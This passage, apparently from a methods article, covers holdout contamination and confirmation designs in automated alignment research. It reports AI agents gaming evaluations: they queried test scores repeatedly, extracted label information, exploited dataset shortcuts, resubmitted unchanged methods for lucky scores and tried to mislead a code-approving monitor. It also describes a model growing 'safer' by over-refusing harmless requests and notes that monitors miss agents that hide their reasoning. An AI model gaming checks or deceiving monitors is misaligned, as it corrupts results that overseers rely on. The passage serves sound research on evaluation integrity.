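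Web search makes such leaks likely for any public test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that searched the web while it answered medical questions. On the benchmark MedMCQA, the agent found a page with both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. They estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% across six benchmarks, assuming that the leaked questions were as hard as the others.

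*Glasseek* (2026) avoids this assumption by comparing results on the same questions before and after blocking the leaks. The agent Agents-A1 found leaked answers in 11.2% of its attempts at a set of web-search questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 91.6% with the leaks and 46.5% without them. Overall accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. Researchers can find such leaks by reading the agent's search records or having a language model read them. Wang and colleagues' automatic detector found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified on one benchmark, with no false alarms.

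Information can also pass between agents that are meant to be isolated from one another. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 such agents had communicated. If one confirmer copies another's verdict, their agreement looks as convincing as agreement between two separate tests. Researchers who count on isolation therefore need to enforce it in software and check afterwards that it held. One way to check is to put a unique, harmless marker in each agent's files and search the other agents' logs for it.

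### Results that people carry across

People can carry information between the stages without moving any files. Meiklejohn describes a researcher who learns from the holdout that a classifier often confuses two songs, "So Ready" and "Arrow". The researcher adds a measure of rhythm to tell them apart and tests again on the same holdout. This is adaptive reuse of the holdout, even though the classifier never trained on its labels. It is still adaptive reuse if a different agent runs the test or the exact score is forgotten.

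The holdout is spoiled only for claims that its results influenced. Meiklejohn notes that a recording used to tune a song recognizer can still serve as a holdout in an unrelated study of crowd noise, as long as that study reuses none of the choices made after the test. When in doubt, Meiklejohn counts the recording as already used.

Each time a team reruns a failed confirmation, a false claim gets another chance to pass. Teams are tempted to rerun because any failure could be bad luck. If they publish only the success, it looks like the result of a single test.

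Choosing the holdout after seeing the results makes a method look better than it is, and so does choosing an easy test. Automated systems also choose easy tests. Luo and colleagues asked AI Scientist v2 to pick benchmarks from a list of 20. When the list included the best known score on each benchmark, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

The fix is to name the confirmation data in the frozen plan and keep a permanent log of every test. Meiklejohn's rebuilt system records which version each evaluation tested and hides the labels until the predictions are complete. Data that do not exist yet offer further protection. On 13 August 2026, Meiklejohn ran the recognizer during a live Goose show, and it named the right song at least once in 10 of the 12 performances. It also wrongly switched to another song three times, and the record is too incomplete to calculate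 an overall accuracy score.

### When nothing leaks and the claim is still wrong

A claim can pass a perfectly isolated test if the search data and the confirmation data share a flaw, as in the coffee and smoking example. The shared flaw can also be in the measurement. The Goose project also tried to measure how much the band improvised. Where the agent's program lacked the real musical boundaries, it treated the first and last 90 seconds of each track as composed and the rest as improvised. Many composed sections last longer than that, so the program counted minutes of written music as improvisation.

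Meiklejohn had the agent check the method on 44 performances that had not been used to set its cutoffs, 38 of which were long enough to analyze. The check exposed the fault because it compared the program's output with what the band was playing. A test that applied the 90-second rule to new recordings and looked only at the numbers it produced would have missed the fault. The written plan for the next round of research rejected the rule, but the agent's first program used it again.

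Suppose an agent claims that the band improvised more in one year than in another, when the band only played songs with longer composed openings that year. The 90-second rule would produce the same false difference in the search data and the confirmation data. If that difference is three times the standard error of the comparison, a one-sided test at 0.05 will support the false claim 91% of the time. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and leave the false difference unchanged, so the claim would pass almost every time.

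To find such a flaw, the researchers need a second way of measuring the same thing. Before freezing the claim, they could ask people who know the songs to mark where the composed part ends in a random sample of recordings, and compare those marks with the program's.

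## Two-stage designs in automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of Claude agents did some of this research. In the first, the agents could query the test set without limit, so the researchers needed other data to confirm what the agents had found. In the second, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents from the start and kept a different kind of test for the end.

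### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong language model trains on labels produced by a weaker one. Many of the labels are wrong, and a good training method would let the strong model learn the task without copying the mistakes.

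Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), asked agents to find such a method. They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, "teacher" is the teacher's own accuracy, and "ceiling" is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

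The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, totaling 800 agent-hours. They chose their own experiments and shared code and findings. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and the search cost about $18,000.

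### What the agents did with unlimited scores

The agents had no direct access to the correct labels. They sent their predictions for the test items to a remote server, which returned a PGR, and they could do this as often as they liked. The agents therefore used test scores to guide their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". The PGR of 0.97 is an exploratory result, and some of it may be due to selection bias.

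In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the cycle. Agents also found a way to extract information about the correct labels from the scores.

Only a very strict limit on submissions, about ten over hundreds of hours, suppressed this behaviour. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still did the same things. The Ladder, which releases a new score only after a clear improvement, might work better because it limits what each score reveals.

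Agents also exploited how the researchers had built the datasets. Besides the chat task, the researchers used one dataset for judging answers to mathematics problems and another for judging computer programs. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that answer. The programs came from several language models, and one agent worked out how to group them by model and which groups contained more correct programs. Agents ran their own tests on the programs as well, to see which worked.

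These tricks produce correct labels but provide no evidence about how a weak model can supervise a strong one. The researchers had not predicted any of them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them. They ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and kept the other two datasets to test whether the methods found in that search transferred.

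### Why different test problems missed the shortcuts

Each dataset had a second test set that differed from the training data. In mathematics, for example, the agents trained on problems from a large general collection, and the second test set used problems from AIME, an American competition. Methods that relied on shortcuts in the mathematics and programming data passed these out-of-distribution tests, which researchers often use to catch models that have learned a shortcut.

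This probably happened because the second test sets contained new problems but kept the features the shortcuts relied on. If the most common answer is usually correct for competition problems too, an agent that always picks it will score well on both test sets. The harder programming problems came from the same collection as the easier ones, and their solutions probably came from the same language models.

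A better test would remove the suspected shortcut. For instance, researchers could choose mathematics problems so that the most common answer is right only half the time. An agent that always picked that answer would then do no better than guessing. But researchers can remove only the shortcuts they have thought of. Wen and colleagues recommend searching on several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones, which might also expose shortcuts that nobody suspects.

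### Later tests of the agents' methods

Wen and colleagues ran their own test on new datasets by applying two methods from the chat search to mathematics and programming. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not add or remove any part of a method. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programming. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgements, which were much weaker for programs than for mathematics.

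This is good evidence that the best method does not depend only on quirks of the chat test items. It is also unlikely to depend on the known shortcuts in the other two datasets, because the agents developed it on chat data. But the researchers adjusted the settings on the new datasets, which gave them a few more tries, so these scores may also be slightly too high.

They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples and uses those estimates to correct the labels. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

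Anthropic describes the production-scale trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives that method a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, compared with 0.97 for the best one. The best method may therefore still work at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two replies. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the failure, so it needs its own test.

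### How much to direct the search

Wen and colleagues also compared ways of organizing the search. In the main run, each agent had a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as interpreting the model's internal workings or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions and soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own predictions. It still reached almost three times the human PGR, but it improved more slowly than the directed team and finished lower.

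Detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to full training, agents rushed into compute-intensive runs based on untested assumptions. Without the sequence, they first tested an assumption using little compute and trained a full model only if it held. Giving the agents a long list of specific ideas written in advance also led to much worse results. These observations about workflow come from development runs, and the researchers did not check them at full scale.

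The evidence for varied starting directions is also thin, because there was only one team of each kind. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with seven teams of each kind, all working on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Some teams started with no human idea, some with one idea shared by all five agents, and some with five different ideas. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. All three kinds of team ended with similar scores, with the no-idea teams slightly ahead.

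The two results may be compatible. The April directions were vague, while the August ones were specific proposals that the agents had to implement before trying anything else. The August teams also shared a survey of earlier research, which may have led them towards the same methods.

### Separate data for ten alignment failures

The August experiment, in which agents worked on ten known faults of language models, fixed several weaknesses in the first design. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they tried to improve had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The agents never saw any test items. They submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator ran and scored it. They could still use the scores to guide their search, but they could not adjust their answers to individual test items.

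| Evaluation | What the agents learned | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five search benchmarks | A score after every attempt | Guide the search |
| Three tests of general ability | Whether the method passed | Reject methods that damage the model |
| One hidden benchmark | Nothing | Test the top method, then choose among the leading ones |
| Petri audits | Nothing | Test the chosen method |

The search score favored methods that improved on every benchmark. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scored 43%, while the ordinary average would be 63%. A method that failed to improve on one of the benchmarks scored zero.

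Chen and colleagues tested whether searching on several benchmarks was necessary. They gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text from a document or tool. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. Three larger teams each searched on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods also generalized poorly, changing the average score on unseen benchmarks by less than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1.

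The hidden benchmark had to measure the same kind of failure in a different setting. For deception, the agents searched on one benchmark and the researchers kept another, with new scenarios, for testing. For power seeking, the researchers could not find a second benchmark, so they divided the games in one benchmark between search and testing. Any fault in how that benchmark measures power seeking would therefore affect both.

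The hidden data belonged to a separate user account on the computer. File permissions prevented the agents from reading it, so the isolation did not depend on the agents following instructions.

### Papers written before the results

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, including the training objective, data and settings, and explaining why it expected the method to work. The software froze the paper and later posted it alongside the result, so an agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the score. One monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. Any change to the code required a new approval.

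The attempts were still exploratory, but the papers left a complete record of them, with 1,601 methods across all ten failures.

### From hidden benchmark to final test

At the end of each search, the researchers scored the top method on the hidden benchmark. It beat the untrained model on all ten failures. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all ten would succeed about once in 1,000 times. This was a proper confirmatory test because the search scores alone determined the top method.

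The researchers then used the hidden benchmark again to choose one of the leading methods per failure for further tests, taking the one with the highest score. This introduced some selection bias. The benchmarks averaged about 200 items, so if three equally good methods each passed half of them, the best score would be up to 3 percentage points too high. Chen and colleagues say that the hidden benchmark became a validation set for this choice and that Petri was the test.

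Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. No one had used Petri scores to choose the methods. In conversations of one, three and five turns, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure.

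For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods lower on the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5, and 2.1. The winners thus showed little or no measurable benefit over the mid-ranked methods. The researchers suggest that the search benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits. Selection bias could also have contributed.

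Petri was not fully independent of the search because both used Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the search, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in Petri, so the two stages could overlook the same kinds of deception.

### Tests on larger models

Chen and colleagues also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search, and the gains persisted on the hidden benchmark and in the Petri audits. The Petri result is the stronger evidence because the researchers had chosen these methods partly for their scores on the hidden benchmark. A method that happened to suit the benchmark's items might do well on them again with a larger model.

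In a separate trial with a much stronger model, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The agent tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

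In this trial, however, the agent used Petri scores to guide its search, so the 65% is an exploratory result. The comparison with the released model also covers only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix.

### How large the upward bias might be

According to Anthropic, the best methods in the main experiment closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the search benchmarks. Each figure is the best of about 150 scores, and a rough calculation suggests how large the selection bias could be. Suppose there are four search benchmarks with 200 items each, the untrained model passes 50% of the items, and all 150 methods truly raise this to 75%, which closes half the gap. If the errors are independent, the best method will appear to close about 58% of the gap, which is 8 percentage points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, since the methods were not equally good and the evaluator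 may have used the same items each time.

A bias of this size matters little for deception, where the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and six human proposals averaged 20%. It matters more for the weakest results, such as a method that appears to close 26% of the gap. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But only the agents could learn from their scores, which is a bigger problem for this comparison than selection bias.

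The tests of general ability have a different weakness in that they can miss moderate declines. A method failed only if its score was clearly below the untrained model's, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with 200 or 300 questions per test. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was large enough to fail the test. But ten declines out of ten are as unlikely to happen by chance as ten successes out of ten on the hidden benchmark, so the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

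### Attempts to cheat

After each run, a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious and confirmed 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

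If an agent scores the same method five times with independent errors, the highest score will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. An evaluator could remove most of the incentive for reruns by averaging all scores for identical code.

The cheating did little damage. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the researchers reported none of the 39 attempts as a winning method. Lucky reruns also cannot affect the hidden benchmark directly, because the agents never saw its scores.

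The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that hid its reasons better could make a rerun look like an ordinary replication.

### When both stages share a faulty measure

Separate data and good monitoring do not help if the score itself rewards the wrong behaviour. Chen and colleagues nearly ran into this problem when twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The best version scored 48 points on the combined safety measure, but it had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected any version that refused noticeably more harmless requests than the original model, which left a best score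 of only 22 points.

If the search had measured only harmful behaviour, it would have favoured the model that refused too often. Testing harmful behaviour again on fresh conversations would have confirmed that choice, because a model that refuses more requests also gives fewer harmful answers there.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research has this problem in a harder-to-fix form. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a powerful AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Researchers cannot safely release the system to find out, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how much those substitutes reveal.

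A second stage may repeat the first stage's error. If an honesty test misses a certain kind of lie, an agent searching for high scores can end up with a model that tells such lies, and the model will pass the same test on new questions. A human reviewer who would make the same mistake won't catch it. Bowkis and colleagues add that training agents to win human approval makes their remaining errors more likely to be ones that people fail to notice. This can happen even if no agent intends to deceive.

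Combining many studies can make the problem worse. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study would always find a safe model safe, but would also find an unsafe model safe half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them find any model safe. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%, and another hundred studies based on that assumption would hardly reduce it.

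Bowkis and colleagues use the weak-to-strong experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people choose the measure and agents optimize it. They expect agents to later propose their own measures. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that optimizes it.

A related limit is that researchers can calculate PGR only if they know the correct labels, because the formula includes the performance of a student trained on them. When people supervise a system that knows more than they do, those labels may not exist. Researchers would then have to trust that a method which worked on questions with known answers also works on questions without them.

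### Starting with what can be measured

Chen, Wen and Kirchner replied to this argument in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of their August paper. They argued that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. The revised version says more cautiously that this is determined by benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. Its title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

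The revised wording is more accurate, since people chose the benchmarks and language models graded many of the answers. But the reply is sound for the failures it covers. Researchers have studied sycophancy and jailbreaks for years and can measure each in several ways, so a fix that exploits one benchmark will probably fail on another, as happened to the teams that searched on only one. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and note that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark.

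Wen and colleagues hope that progress on measurable problems will help with the others. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train agents for tasks that people cannot grade well. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody could directly check whether this had worked, because people cannot grade those tasks well enough.

Researchers have proposed studying the problem on tasks that are hard for the supervisors but have a known answer. In one design, non-experts supervise an agent on work that an expert can grade afterwards. In another, an agent receives the notes and code from a completed research project whose results appeared after the agent's training cutoff, and has to continue the project. Researchers can then compare its conclusions with the original team's.
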